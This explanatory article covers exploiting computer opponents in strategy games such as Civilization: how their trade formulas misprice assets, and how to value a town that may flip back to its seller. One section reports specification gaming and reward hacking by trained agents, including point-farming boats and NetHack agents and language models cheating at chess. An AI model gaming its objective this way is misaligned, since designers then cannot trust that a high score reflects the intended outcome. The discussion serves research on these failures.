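# Exploiting game AI: trade loops, mispriced assets and specification gaming

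## What it means to exploit a game AI

In *Civilization III*, Firaxis's 2001 strategy game, a human player competes against rival nations run by the computer. On a fan forum, blackheart's *Selling Cities* describes a trick that other players had reported. The player founds a tiny town right beside their capital, sells it to a rival for a technology, and keeps the technology when the capital's cultural pull brings the town back a few turns later.

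Blackheart had never tried the trick, and others replied that it was no longer possible. Firaxis had removed city sales from the game early on, probably because of it. The mistake behind the trick is still a general one. According to players in *Old version of Civ 3 / Trading Towns*, the computer rival's pricing rule put a very high price on any town, even tundra settlements that produced almost nothing. If the trick worked as players described, the price also didn't depend on how long the buyer would keep the town. Exploiting a game AI means profiting from this kind of gap between the number a program acts on and what that number is meant to represent.

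### Opponents, valuations and proxies

A scripted opponent is a computer player whose decisions follow rules and formulas that programmers wrote. The ghosts in *Pac-Man* are an old example. O'Reilly's *Finite State Machines* describes them as roaming, chasing or evading, depending on what the player does. A chasing ghost may start to flee, for instance, when the player eats a power pill. Programmers like this design because it is fairly easy to understand and debug, and players can learn it for the same reason.

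A learned opponent gets its judgement from training. It may learn by self-play, in which a program improves by playing against itself, or from text, as a language model does. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reprints DeepMind researcher David Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by self-play. Over forty days, it arrived at the corner openings that people had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own. Nobody wrote those preferences down, so there is no formula for a player or developer to look up.

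Both sorts of opponent depend on a valuation function, the rule or network that turns an asset, a deal or a position into a number the AI acts on. The idea goes back to chess, where Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed a formula f(P) that estimates how good a position P is. Hsu (2025), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, explains that a program needs such a formula because it usually cannot search to the end of the game and must score the position where its search stops. Similarly, no program can work out what a town will have contributed by the last turn, so the formula that prices it has to use things the program can count now.

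That makes the price a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) distinguishes the ideal specification (what the designer has in mind), the design specification (the proxy that the designer writes into the system) and the revealed specification (what the system then does). The paper is about machine learning, but the distinction applies equally to a scripted game AI. In this example, the ideal specification is that the computer player never gives more for a town than the town will be worth to it. The design specification is a formula that scores towns. The revealed specification is the computer player's behavior in the sale, where it trades away a technology for a town it is about to lose.

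### Two directions

In the town sale an outsider exploits the AI's valuation, but a learning agent can also exploit the objective its own designers gave it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines the term as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". The best-known case is a racing boat that circles a lagoon for points and never finishes the race. The paper also describes a simpler case, in which researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm turned the red block upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking the blocks.

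Researchers often can't train an agent by rewarding only the outcome they want. Dharna and colleagues discuss *NetHack*, a game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return with it to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but an untrained agent succeeds so rarely that rewarding success alone teaches it nothing. Researchers therefore train agents on the game's score, which goes up for killing monsters, collecting gold and descending. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

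Krakovna and colleagues blame the specification rather than the learning algorithm. An algorithm that finds a loophole is working well, and a better algorithm will find stranger loopholes that a weaker one would miss. So the quality of the specification matters more as agents improve.

Both directions involve exploiting an imperfect proxy until it no longer matches the goal, but they differ in who does the exploiting and who loses. A player who sells a doomed town gains at the expense of a rival that is not optimising anything in particular and only uses a formula to accept or refuse each offer. An agent that camps in *NetHack* raises its own score without an adversary, and the designer loses out. Learned opponents can look like a mixture of the two, since training did optimise them for something. But once training has ended, a player who looks for positions that the network misjudges is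 exploiting a finished valuation, as in the town sale, however sophisticated the network may be.

### The dispute over words

People who write about the second direction do not agree on what to call it. Dharna and colleagues treat "reward hacking" and "specification gaming" as synonyms and divide the cases by where the fault lies. Either the reward itself is wrong, or the reward is reasonable but bugs or gaps in the environment let the agent skip the challenge. They add that the line between the two is fuzzy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, and it appears in the conference proceedings as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.

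Writers disagree more sharply about whether exploitation has to involve training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) notes that some writers use "reward hacking" only for what happens during reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by rewarding its results, while others use it for any exploitation of an evaluation, including by a finished model in use. The paper's own test for specification gaming does not mention training. An action counts if the model's developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly under the evaluation function.

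A forum post, *confusion around the term reward hacking*, argues that using the term loosely does real damage, because it covers two phenomena that can occur separately. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces behaviour that the developers would have preferred not to reward. In "task gaming", a model cheats at a task it was given in words. Training might teach a model to overuse the word "genuinely" because the reward happened to favour it, which would be misspecified-reward exploitation without task gaming. The post speculates that the reverse could also happen, if sound training made a model persistent and the persistence carried over too far, leading it to cheat. One of the post's examples is a paper on language models that cheat at chess. The paper introduces the subject with cases of agents exploiting a faulty training reward, then demonstrates cheating in finished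 models without examining how they were trained. A reader could easily conclude that the paper had traced the cheating to a bad reward.

The post seems right that watching a model cheat at a game does not show where the habit came from. The evaluation group METR, which uses "reward hacking" broadly, concedes in a footnote that models receive no reward for their scores on its tests. The post would reserve the term for faulty training rewards, but a slightly broader convention fits existing usage better. Under it, specification gaming is the general term for satisfying the literal objective without achieving what its designer intended, and reward hacking is specification gaming by an agent that was trained on a reward signal or is trying to maximise one.

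### When a proxy is hackable

Skalse and colleagues' definition needs two pieces of vocabulary. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the return J of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect, usually with later rewards counting for less. Let J₁ be the return under the proxy and J₂ the return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

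J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Suppose a dungeon game awards one point for each monster killed, but its designer cares only about how many levels the agent descends.

| Policy | Proxy return (monsters killed) | True return (levels descended) |
|---|---|---|
| Head straight for the stairs | 10 | 8 |
| Clear each level, then descend | 30 | 4 |
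| Stay on the first level and wait for monsters | 60 | 0 |

Any two rows satisfy the definition, and training that climbs the middle column goes down the right-hand one.

Skalse and colleagues' example of a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen shows how little it takes to make a proxy hackable. If each room is truly worth 1, a proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no change of policy can raise the proxy and lower the true return. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Rounding can also make a proxy hackable. If the true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that scores every room as 1 is still safe. If the kitchen's true value is 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it scores the attic and bedroom together (truly worth 2.5) above the kitchen alone.

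By their main theorem, if the agent may choose among all policies, including those that randomise, every pair of rewards is hackable unless the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum, with each reward multiplied by how often the policy collects it, and two such sums that differ in any substantial way will rank some pair of policies differently. If the agent is restricted to a finite list of policies, some other pairs of rewards are also unhackable.

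Calling a proxy "hackable" is of limited use in testing a particular game, because the label fits nearly every proxy. It means that a harmful switch exists, but not that training would find it, and Skalse and colleagues call their own definitions conservative. Laidlaw and colleagues propose a more practical test in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). They start with a base policy, such as the way people normally behave, and require the proxy to correlate with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is then hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy does. Suppose ordinary players in the dungeon clear each level before descending, and score correlates with depth in their games. An agent that waits on the first level has then hacked its reward, because it has done worse than those players.

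### The player as adversary

The town sale fits neither definition. Both compare policies that the AI, or the process that trains it, might move between, but a scripted opponent has only one policy. At a stretch, one could say that the rival maximises its valuation, since it accepts only deals that its formula scores as gains. Even then, neither definition covers the role of the other party, who picked out the ruinous deal.

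Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, do have one. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people steer by it. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a "regulator" who cannot see the true goal G and acts on a metric M, allowing every state of affairs in which M reaches some threshold. This is very nearly a description of a computer rival looking at a trade offer. They then list four ways in which the link between M and G can break:

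- *Regressional*: choosing high values of M also chooses lucky errors in M.
- *Extremal*: choosing extreme values leads into territory where the old relationship no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link.
- *Adversarial*: another agent, with different goals, breaks it.

The fourth is the town sale. In the simplest model, the regulator's metric is M = G + X, where G is the true goal and X is error. A regulator who accepts only high values of M will accept some large errors, so a computer rival would sometimes overpay even if every trader were honest. An adversary who knows the rule makes this worse by choosing what to offer according to X. In the town sale, X is all the value that the formula counts but the buyer will not be there to enjoy.

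Manheim and Garrabrant also describe the "cobra effect". The name comes from a story, which they call supposed, that British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. A player who uses settlers to found a worthless town just to sell it is doing much the same thing.

"Adversarial Goodhart" fits this kind of exploitation well, but not perfectly. *(Some?) Possible Multi-Agent Goodhart Interactions* acknowledges that the picture of one agent and one regulator is incomplete, and *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2018) extends the list to failures such as input spoofing and coordination failures. The term's meaning has also shifted. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), it refers to a trained policy that actively manipulates its own proxy, which makes the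 AI the exploiter rather than the target. Manheim and Garrabrant's sense is the right one for a player who exploits a price formula.

### One bad deal, or the same deal again

Some exploits only need to work once. In *Civilization VI*, a player who reported an *AI Peace Deal Bug/Exploit* was negotiating the end of a war that was not going especially well. The computer had offered about 6 gold per turn. The player instead asked for every city except the capital, pressed the button that makes a deal "more equitable", and got them all, which left little else to take from that rival.

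Other exploits are loops, sequences of actions that leave the player richer and able to start again. In *city roulette*, a *Civilization V* player had sold a captured city to another nation for all its available gold, and wondered about declaring war on the buyer, retaking the city and selling it to someone else. No single sale has to be outrageous for this to be an exploit, as long as the player returns to the starting position with a profit. That condition has a formal test.

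Some loops exploit the game's rules and don't depend on a computer opponent mispricing anything. *Water Finds a Crack* (2011), a Game Developer column by the *Civilization* designer Soren Johnson, describes *Civilization III* players who planted forests and chopped them down on every tile they owned, gaining ten units of production each time. Patch notes that Jeffrey Morris of Firaxis posted for the game address both kinds of problem. They limit the production bonus from clearing forest to once per game, and they stop players from extorting more than 200 million gold per turn from the computer.

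Limiting how much a player can gain from one trade is a different fix from stopping the player from repeating it, and a developer who confuses the two can release a patch that leaves the exploit in place. A later update to *Civilization VI* capped what the computer would pay in a single trade. A player complained in the *Antarctic Late Summer Patch Discussion Thread* that anyone could get around the cap by repeating the same small trade until the total matched what one big trade would have brought in without it.

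## Reading how a scripted opponent prices a deal

Developers can find exploits like these by reading the source code, and for some games players can too. Firaxis released much of the C++ code of *Civilization IV* so that fans could modify the game, and several of them read it to work out how computer rivals value a trade. One of them, Ghpstage, started a forum thread to calculate a value for every kind of deal and to find out why rivals offer corn for iron as if it were a fair swap.

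### Two totals and a comparison

The function `AI_dealVal` goes down the list of things that one side is offering, gets a value for each from a separate function, and adds the values together. The list can include technologies, resources, cities, maps, lump sums and gold per turn, as well as promises to make peace, declare war on someone or adopt a religion. If the two players are at war with each other, the function adds a further value for ending the war. A second function, `AI_considerOffer`, compares the totals for the two sides. The rival accepts a new deal if

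value of what it receives ≥ value of what it gives.

The rival accepts a deal even when its formula values both sides equally, so it has no margin for error. If the formula overstates what the rival receives by even a little, it can accept a deal that leaves it worse off.

As far as Ghpstage could tell, the code calculates both totals from the receiver's position. A rival considering selling its iron calculates what the iron would be worth to the human player, using the same function it would use as the buyer, rather than what it would lose by giving the iron up. The two values can differ widely, for instance when the seller is about to fight a war and the buyer isn't.

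Before comparing the totals for a new deal, the code also checks each item on the rival's side for a reason to refuse outright, such as a dislike of the other player or a wish to keep a technology to itself for now. Offering more gold can't overcome such a refusal, so a tester has to distinguish deals the rival rejects on price from those it rejects before considering the price.

### Gold now and gold later

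The totals are in points that the game never displays. According to players in *My personal thread*, a long discussion of the game's hidden rules, a lump sum counts for 2 points per gold, or 3 if the rival is in financial trouble.

Players can tell which rate applies from the gold amounts in a rival's counter-offers. The game rounds values in these offers to multiples of 10 points, which is 5 gold at the normal rate and about 3 gold at the higher one. One player noticed that rivals sometimes asked for gold in steps of 3 instead of 5, traced the difference to this rule, and confirmed it in a quick test game.

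Another thread, *AI trade valuation quest*, gives the test for financial trouble. Roughly, the code adds up a rival's output of gold and research and subtracts its expenses. The rival is in trouble if less than 40 percent is left. That threshold drops by 12 points if the rival has a war planned and by 8 if it is neglecting science.

The quoted code also appears to contain a sign error. When a rival pays gold per turn to other players, the code adds the payment to the rival's expenses as a negative number, which lowers expenses when it should raise them. A rival that pays out 20 gold per turn therefore looks financially healthier than if it paid nothing. The thread's summary of the function gives the correct sign, so a reader who relied on the summary would miss the problem.

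For gold per turn, the code multiplies the payment by ten turns and then by the same 2 or 3, so one gold per turn is worth 20 points, or 30 to a rival in trouble. A human player must wait ten turns before cancelling a deal, but the rival does not reconsider a deal until the twentieth turn, so its payments normally run for at least nineteen. A rival that promises 15 gold per turn therefore values the promise at 150 gold but normally pays at least 285.

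This mistake largely cancels out in trades of a resource for gold per turn, because the resource's price also assumes ten turns, but nothing offsets it when a rival gives something away. Rivals on good terms with a player sometimes grant requests for help, up to a limit in points. Ghpstage calculated that a player who asks for gold per turn should end up with 1.9 times as much as one who asks for a lump sum.

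### The price of a resource

Most resources that make cities healthier or happier follow one simple formula:

price in points = (smaller city count + 3) × 30.

The "smaller city count" is the number of cities owned by the buyer or the seller, whichever has fewer. If that number is seven, the price is (7 + 3) × 30 = 300 points. At 20 points for each gold per turn, the buyer pays 15 gold per turn. If financial trouble has raised the rate to 30 points, 10 gold per turn is enough.

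The formula starts with 100 points for each unit of health or happiness that a resource provides. The code divides this by ten, multiplies the result by 30 percent of the city count plus three, and then multiplies by the ten turns of the deal. The players who worked this out initially left out the division by ten, so they priced an ordinary resource at 3,000 points, or 150 gold per turn, which was implausible to anyone who had played the game.

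They tested the corrected version in two games, and at first it seemed to fail. Shaka, one of the computer rivals, was willing to take 13 gold per turn for clams when the formula predicted 19. But Shaka was in financial trouble, and both figures fit the price of 390 points that the formula gives for ten cities. Dividing 390 by the usual 20 gives 19.5, while dividing it by 30 gives 13. The offer therefore confirmed both the price and the larger divisor for a rival in financial trouble.

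The formula doesn't count the extra health or happiness that some buildings give a city from particular resources, so deer and gems cost the same. Gold and ivory are exceptions because they have other uses, and a seller that is the buyer's voluntary vassal is paid half the usual price. The players expected the formula to stop working once a buyer had founded a corporation, which gives some resources another use.

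Resources with military or industrial uses get points for everything they make possible. For example, the code gives 50 points for a unit that cannot be built without the resource and 80 for railroads, then adjusts for circumstances. *AI trade valuation quest* works through iron's value for building the ironclad, a warship. The 50 points fall to 25 if only one of an empire's four cities is on the coast, then double to 50 if the empire can already build the ship, and rise to 75 if the ship also belongs to the current era. This is a player's interpretation of the code, and the player later warned that it might contain mistakes. The player at first concluded that iron would be cheaper to buy from inland nations, but Ghpstage objected that if the buyer's position sets the price, an inland *buyer* should pay less.

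The same thread largely explains the corn-for-iron offers. When a rival proposes a swap of resources, the code picks one of the rival's surplus resources at random and one of the other player's. If the other player is human, the rival goes ahead if what it would receive is worth at least as much as what it would give. Corn for iron passes easily because the check has no limit on how bad the deal can be for the human. If the other player is another computer rival, the code skips the comparison and makes the deal, so correcting the game's prices would not affect those trades.

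The scripted opponent prices maps more simply. It counts the tiles that the seller has seen and the buyer hasn't, at half a point for each land tile and a tenth of a point for each water tile. After the sale the buyer has seen those tiles too, so the same map is worth nothing to it.

### Vox Populi: one price for buying, another for selling

*Vox Populi*, a fan-made overhaul of *Civilization V*, uses a more complex formula to value strategic resources such as horses, iron and uranium. The forum post *Strategic Resource Valuation* (2022) sets out the formula in four steps and applies it to real trades. At standard game speed, one gold per turn is worth 40 points.

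The formula starts with a base value of 50 points, which rises by 25 with each era. It adds an amount that depends on the payer's spare income, then applies multipliers for military strength, distance, the two players' stocks of the resource, and how friendly the rival is. Finally, it reduces the price of each additional unit as the buyer's surplus grows.

In the main example, the player sells three horses to Theodora, a friendly computer rival, in the Industrial Era. The code rounds down to a multiple of 5 after each step.

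| Step | Calculation | Value of one horse |
|---|---|---|
| Base value in the Industrial Era | 50 + 4 × 25 | 150 |
| Theodora has 26 spare gold per turn | 150 + 5 × √(26/4) = 162.7 | 160 |
| The player's army is stronger | 160 × 0.8 = 128 | 125 |
| Theodora has 31 horses, the player 29 | 125 × 31/29 = 133.6 | 130 |
| Theodora is friendly | 130 × 1.1 = 143 | 140 |

Theodora already has one surplus horse, so the three new ones would be her second, third and fourth. The formula multiplies their values by 0.85, 0.7 and 0.55:

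140 × (0.85 + 0.7 + 0.55) = 294 points.

Dividing by 40 gives 7.35, which the code rounds up to 8 gold per turn. Without the reduction for surplus horses, the price would have been 420 points, or 11 gold per turn.

The post also calculates what the player would pay to buy from Theodora. Three iron would cost 1,575 points, or 40 gold per turn. Iron has the same base value as horses, but the player pays more here because they have a large income, a stronger army and more iron than Theodora. By the stated formula, the player's spare income of 845 gold per turn should raise the price from 150 to 215, but the post gives 225. The post says that it skips some technical details.

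A rival has some protection when it sells for more than it pays, since anyone who buys from it and sells straight back loses money. Most of the multipliers widen this gap. For example, a rival facing a stronger army charges 1.45 times as much for its own resources and pays only 0.8 times as much for the other player's. Friendliness narrows the gap, because a friendly rival sells at 0.9 times the price and buys at 1.1 times. If nothing else separated the two prices, a player who could resell the same iron to the same rival would make a profit.

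Another oddity is that the multiplier for stocks makes Theodora pay slightly more per horse because she already has more horses than the player. The writer of the post couldn't see why, and another player suggested removing the multiplier, since what matters to a buyer is whether it needs horses and who can supply them.

A rival can also offer less for a resource than its formula's valuation because it cannot afford more. According to CivFanatics' *Subsidies and Aggressive Trading Practices*, a rival will only promise as much gold per turn as it is currently making in profit. A low offer for silk may therefore reflect the rival's budget more than its valuation of silk.

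### Freeciv: a benefit shrinks with delay

The *Civilization IV* code multiplies gold per turn by ten, so a payment on the tenth turn counts for as much as one on the first. Freeciv, an open-source game modelled on the *Civilization* series, has a general way to make later benefits count for less. Its function `amortize` calculates

amortize(benefit, delay) = benefit × (1 − 1/MORT)^delay.

Freeciv's *advtools.h File Reference* for version 3.1 gives the constant MORT as 24, so each turn of delay multiplies a benefit's value by 23/24. A benefit of 100 is worth about 65 if it arrives in ten turns and about 43 in twenty.

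Freeciv21 is an offshoot of the game, and Freeciv21's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* explains the function with a choice between two incomes. Is it better to receive $5 a year starting now, or $10 a year starting in five years? If an income of N per turn starts after Y turns and never stops, and q stands for 23/24, its present value is the sum of an infinite geometric series:

N × q^Y / (1 − q).

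Since 1 − q is 1/24, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by 24. If each year is one turn, the immediate $5 is worth 5 × 24 = 120. The delayed $10 is worth 10 × q⁵ × 24, or about 194, so waiting is better. The factor of 24 applies to every option, so a program that only ranks its options can ignore it. The discount equals an interest rate of about 4.3 percent per turn.

The documentation calls this explanation speculation, says that the function's original programmers probably had something else in mind, and describes the version for military decisions as "a complete mystery". It also warns that the page is more than twenty years old and that nobody has reviewed it for correctness. The function is still in use. Freeciv's *advtools.c File Reference*, for version 3.3, says that it calculates how much less something is worth depending on how long it will take to complete. The code calls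 it when choosing a government, placing settlers, improving land and deciding on wars. None of the callers listed in that reference appears to deal with treaties.

Discounting accounts for delay. A library that takes thirty turns to build should be valued below one that takes five, and `amortize` ensures this. But the income in the example starts late and then continues forever. The discount doesn't account for the chance that the income will stop because the city revolts, an enemy captures it or the other party cancels the deal.

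The price of an asset that may return to its seller needs to include a chance of return specific to that asset. MORT could account for a fixed chance of loss each turn, since that also shrinks later benefits by a constant factor, but MORT is a single number for the whole game. A value low enough to give a sensible price for a town on the verge of revolt would also make the buyer's own capital look nearly worthless.

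Freeciv does use probabilities elsewhere. To decide whether to attack, it estimates the profit from a battle as

(enemy's loss × chance of winning) − (own loss × chance of losing).

Suppose the enemy unit cost 40 points of production, the attacking unit cost 30, and the attacker has a 70 percent chance of winning. The expected profit is 40 × 0.7 − 30 × 0.3 = 19. The program then subtracts the attacker's upkeep during the operation and discounts the result for the time the operation will take. An estimate of a town's value could have the same structure, with the chance of winning replaced by the chance of keeping the town.

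In *Tech rate and wonders*, a discussion about improving the AI in *Civilization IV*, a player suggested using a discount rate "all through the AI" and thought different rivals could have different rates. That would give impatient rivals a reason to prefer lump sums, which multiplying by ten does not.

### What the formulas assume

All of these formulas simplify in similar ways, although most of the simplifications have exceptions somewhere in the code.

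Scripted opponents generally price a deal by adding up the values of its separate items, so two technologies are worth the sum of their prices even if one is useless without the other. In *A more diplomatic AI*, a player of the space strategy game *Galactic Civilizations* describes paying the Korx, a computer rival already fighting three other civilizations, 1,500 credits to attack a fourth. By the player's account, the price depended only on relative military strength, and the Korx had the strongest military at the time. The four enemies together overwhelmed them. A fourth war is far more dangerous than a first, but additive pricing sets the same price for both. *Vox Populi* is a partial exception because it lowers the price of surplus horses within a single deal, though a player reports that selling horses one at a time avoids the reductions.

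The formulas also price a deal as if it will last its full term. *Civilization IV* values ten turns of a resource as ten turns, even though the deal ends early if the resource is disconnected. Older *Vox Populi* code, which tu_79 posted in *Trade deals price and value*, discounts gold per turn by simple interest of only 0.1 percent per turn, so a promise of 10 gold per turn for twenty turns is worth 196 gold instead of 200. This discount allows a little for delay but is much too small to cover a real risk that the payer will stop paying. The same function prevents a rival from promising more than it can afford, but doesn't check whether others can afford what they promise the rival.

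Some deals have no fixed term, so the program has to assume one. The *Galactic Civilizations* thread includes a proposal to give treaties a default length based on experience. If treaties last 48 turns on average, a research treaty that yields 20 credits' worth of research per turn would be worth 960 credits. The estimate would often be wrong for a particular treaty, but the designer could check it against what happens in play.

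*Civilization IV* does go back to old deals. When a rival reconsiders one after twenty turns, the code uses a different test:

110 × value received ≥ 100 × value given.

This line multiplies what the rival receives by 110, which makes the test easier to pass, so an old deal survives as long as the rival gets at least 91 percent of what it gives. The players who found the line wrongly thought it made rivals demand 10 percent more when a deal comes up for renewal. Ghpstage did find rivals in one saved game who wanted about 10 percent extra for their resources, but this line cannot be the reason.

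Most prices don't depend on earlier deals, even when the rival has already bought the same asset and lost it. *Civilization IV* does keep a running total of what each player has traded or given to a rival, counting one-off trades in full and adding a tenth of a continuing deal's value each turn. This total affects the rival's attitude, which can decide whether it will trade at all but doesn't enter the formula for clams. The limit on how much gold a rival will hand over falls by the amount it has already paid that player. Other prices change because the buyer's possessions have changed, as with maps. In the older *Vox Populi* code, a luxury that the buyer already has is usually worth nothing to it. That protection against repeat sales ends once the buyer loses the asset, as happens in the town sale.

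Finally, the formulas do not predict what the other party will do next. In *A more diplomatic AI*, a *Galactic Civilizations* developer who posts as Draginol explains that the trading screen isn't really AI, but "just a table of values to weight everything". The program that plans a rival's wars is separate from the table that prices its treaties. Draginol accepts that this makes the table exploitable.

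The partial exceptions are mostly about war. In *Civilization IV*, the price of a declaration of war rises by 250 points for each nuclear weapon the target owns, a rule explained in a code comment as "Don't want to get nuked". But under a separate rule, rivals refuse to attack a nuclear power unless the player asking is already at war with it, so a player at peace with the target never sees the higher price.

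The older *Vox Populi* code comes closer to modelling the seller. When a rival buys a strategic resource from a player with a stronger army, it pays three-fifths of the usual price because, according to a code comment, "we might war soon". A separate two-thirds multiplier applies if the seller is nearby, so a strong neighbour gets only 40 percent of the usual price. Another test, with the comment "Good target? Don't sell to them!", triples the price of the rival's own resources if the rival plans a surprise attack on any player except the one it is trading with. tu_79 took this to mean that the rival overcharges players it intends to attack, but a planned attack on the actual buyer can affect the price only through the separate multiplier for attitude.

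## Pricing an asset that can return to its seller

The older *Vox Populi* code that tu_79 posted applies a fixed discount when the seller is a strong neighbour. A developer who can estimate how likely the buyer is to lose the asset can improve on this by calculating the discount from that estimate.

### Value with a chance of return

Suppose an asset yields y each turn, and the buyer multiplies a yield by g for every turn it has to wait. (In Freeciv's `amortize`, g is 23/24.) If the buyer keeps the asset forever, it is worth

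y + gy + g²y + … = y / (1 − g).

At g = 0.95 that comes to 20y, or twenty turns' income.

Reversion is the return of a traded asset to its seller, by revolt, reconquest or cancellation of the deal. Let p be the chance of return, meaning the probability each turn that the buyer loses the asset in this way. If the buyer is sure of the first yield, it collects the second with probability 1 − p, the third with probability (1 − p)², and so on. The value is then

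V = y + g(1 − p)y + g²(1 − p)²y + … = y / (1 − g(1 − p)).

The formula above also has a shorter derivation. Owning the asset now is worth this turn's yield plus the discounted value of owning it next turn, multiplied by the probability that the buyer still has it. This gives V = y + g(1 − p)V, which can be solved for V. If the asset can return to the seller before it has yielded anything, the whole value is multiplied by 1 − p.

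The average stay with the buyer is 1/p turns. At g = 0.95, the formula gives these values:

| Chance of return each turn | Average stay | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | forever | 20y |
| 1% | 100 turns | 16.8y |
| 2% | 50 turns | 14.5y |
| 5% | 20 turns | 10.3y |
| 10% | 10 turns | 6.9y |
| 20% | 5 turns | 4.2y |
| 100% | 1 turn | y |

A chance of about 5.3 percent is enough to halve the value. The asset loses a larger share of its value for more patient buyers. At g = 0.99, the same chance lowers the value from 100y for a permanent asset to about 16y. A buyer that doesn't discount should value the asset at y/p, its yield times the average time the buyer keeps it.

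In financial markets, "reversion" usually means the tendency of a price to drift back towards its average, rather than the return of an asset to its seller. The price of Shaka's clams in *Civilization IV* was low because Shaka was short of money, and it could revert in this financial sense when his finances recover. But a change in price does not cause the clams to go back to Shaka. Trading on a price recovery requires a forecast of the price, whereas p measures whether the buyer will still own the asset. The town sale depends only on ownership, so it would work just as well if the price of towns never changed.

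### The town that flips back

In *Civilization III*, a town "flips" when another nation's culture makes it change sides. Unlike blackheart, the player who started *Cool trick for getting money* had used a version of the town sale. This player flipped a rival's city and sold it to another rich rival, usually for all of the buyer's gold. The player could then usually flip the city back and sell it again.

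The replies describe two cases where the trick would fail. One player warned that a neighbour with a strong culture could keep the city forever. Another sold useless cities back to the rival they had come from, especially when that rival's other cities surrounded them. Either buyer would be unlikely to lose the city, so a high price would be less of a mistake.

In blackheart's thread, one player was sure that Firaxis had removed city sales because of the trick, while another thought it only probable. A third tried to sell a city in a current game, but no rival was interested. These are all forum posts, and Firaxis's own notes are less specific. Morris's list of changes for version 1.16f includes the line "Fixed AI exploit with regards to giving cities away in diplomacy", but doesn't describe the exploit or mention flips. The same version made it "slightly easier to culturally acquire cities",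 which would have made the trick more profitable if sales had continued.

Even the version that ended city sales is uncertain. In *Selling Cities for Techs*, Redbled described selling captured cities to an ally and was told that this would not work from version 1.21f onwards. But the change log that a player reposted in *C3X*, a thread about modifying the game, has no entry about city sales under 1.21f, and Redbled admitted to not knowing much about installing patches. Version 1.16f therefore seems the better guess.

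The chance of a flip is much better documented. Dan Magaha of Firaxis, in *Culture-Flipping Exposed*, listed the factors after talking to Soren Johnson, the game's lead programmer. Fitz (2002), in *Culture Flip Formula*, turned Johnson's forum comments into an equation:

chance of a flip each turn = ((N + S) × C × H × R − T) / D.

When Fitz asked whether R should multiply the troops instead, Johnson confirmed this version. Players mostly used the equation to work out how to keep a conquered city. In a town sale the buyer is the owner and the seller is the foreign power, so the terms have these meanings:

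| Term | Meaning in a town sale |
|---|---|
| N | Citizens of the seller's nationality, counting those who resist the buyer's rule twice |
| S | Tiles inside the seller's borders, out of the 21 in the town's radius |
| C | 2 if the seller has produced more culture in the town than the buyer has, otherwise 1 |
| H | 2 if the town is in disorder, ½ if it is celebrating its ruler, otherwise 1 |
| R | The seller's total culture divided by the buyer's |
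| T | The buyer's combat units in the town |
| D | A distance factor from 500 to 8,000, averaging 2,000, and lowest when the seller's capital is close and the buyer's is far away |

If T is at least as large as the product before it, the town cannot flip.

Consider a town beside the seller's capital. It has one citizen of the seller's nationality, and 20 of its 21 tiles lie inside the seller's borders. It is calm, the seller has produced no extra culture there, the seller's total culture is twice the buyer's, and the buyer has one unit in the town. With D at its minimum, the chance of return is

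((1 + 20) × 1 × 1 × 2 − 1) / 500 = 41/500 = 8.2 percent each turn.

The town stays with the buyer for about 12 turns on average and has an even chance of being gone after eight. At g = 0.95 it is worth 7.8y. A buyer that ignores the flip values it at 20y and so pays the price of a permanent town.

Some of these inputs are extreme. According to a player in *Old version of Civ 3 / Trading Towns*, citizens of a gifted town immediately take the new owner's nationality, which would make N zero. In *Culture Flip Formula*, the player DeepO estimates that a city hemmed in on several sides still keeps three or four tiles of its own. Setting N to 0 and S to 17 lowers the chance of return to 6.6 percent and raises the value to 8.9y, still less than half of 20y. Distance makes more difference, since with D at 2,000 in the original example, the chance would be about 2 percent and the value 14.4y. The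 players never found the exact rule for D.

Players compared the equation with some real flips. In *D=2000, in flip formula*, a player set up two conquered cities with 40 Roman resisters and no garrison, and expected about a 16 percent chance that one would flip to Rome. One did in 3 of 20 trials. That is a good match, but the result would also fit a true chance of 8 or 30 percent. In an ordinary game, Fitz waited about twenty turns for a surrounded Persian city with an estimated 3 percent chance of flipping each turn. The equation also dates from mid-2002, after several patches had changed the rules. According to the log in *C3X*, players could not completely prevent a flip with troops until version 1.17f. The 8.2 percent is therefore an illustration, and the chance may have been different when rivals still bought towns.

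The buyer can lower p by adding troops, but they have little effect in this town. Each extra unit reduces the chance of return by 0.2 percentage points and adds about 0.12y to the town's value. Ruling out a flip would take 42 units. A celebration would do far more, cutting the chance to 4 percent and raising the value to 11.4y, but this town probably has too few people to hold one.

Troops can even make the purchase worse, because players replying to Magaha complained that a garrison disappears when its city flips. If the garrison is worth L, the short derivation becomes V = y + g((1 − p)V − pL), which gives

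V = (y − gpL) / (1 − g(1 − p)).

In the example, V falls to zero when L is about 12.8y, so a rival that would have to risk a garrison worth more than thirteen turns of the town's income should refuse the town even as a gift. Accepting a town may be less of a mistake for *Civilization III*'s rivals, since players in *Trading Towns* say that those rivals receive free defenders with it.

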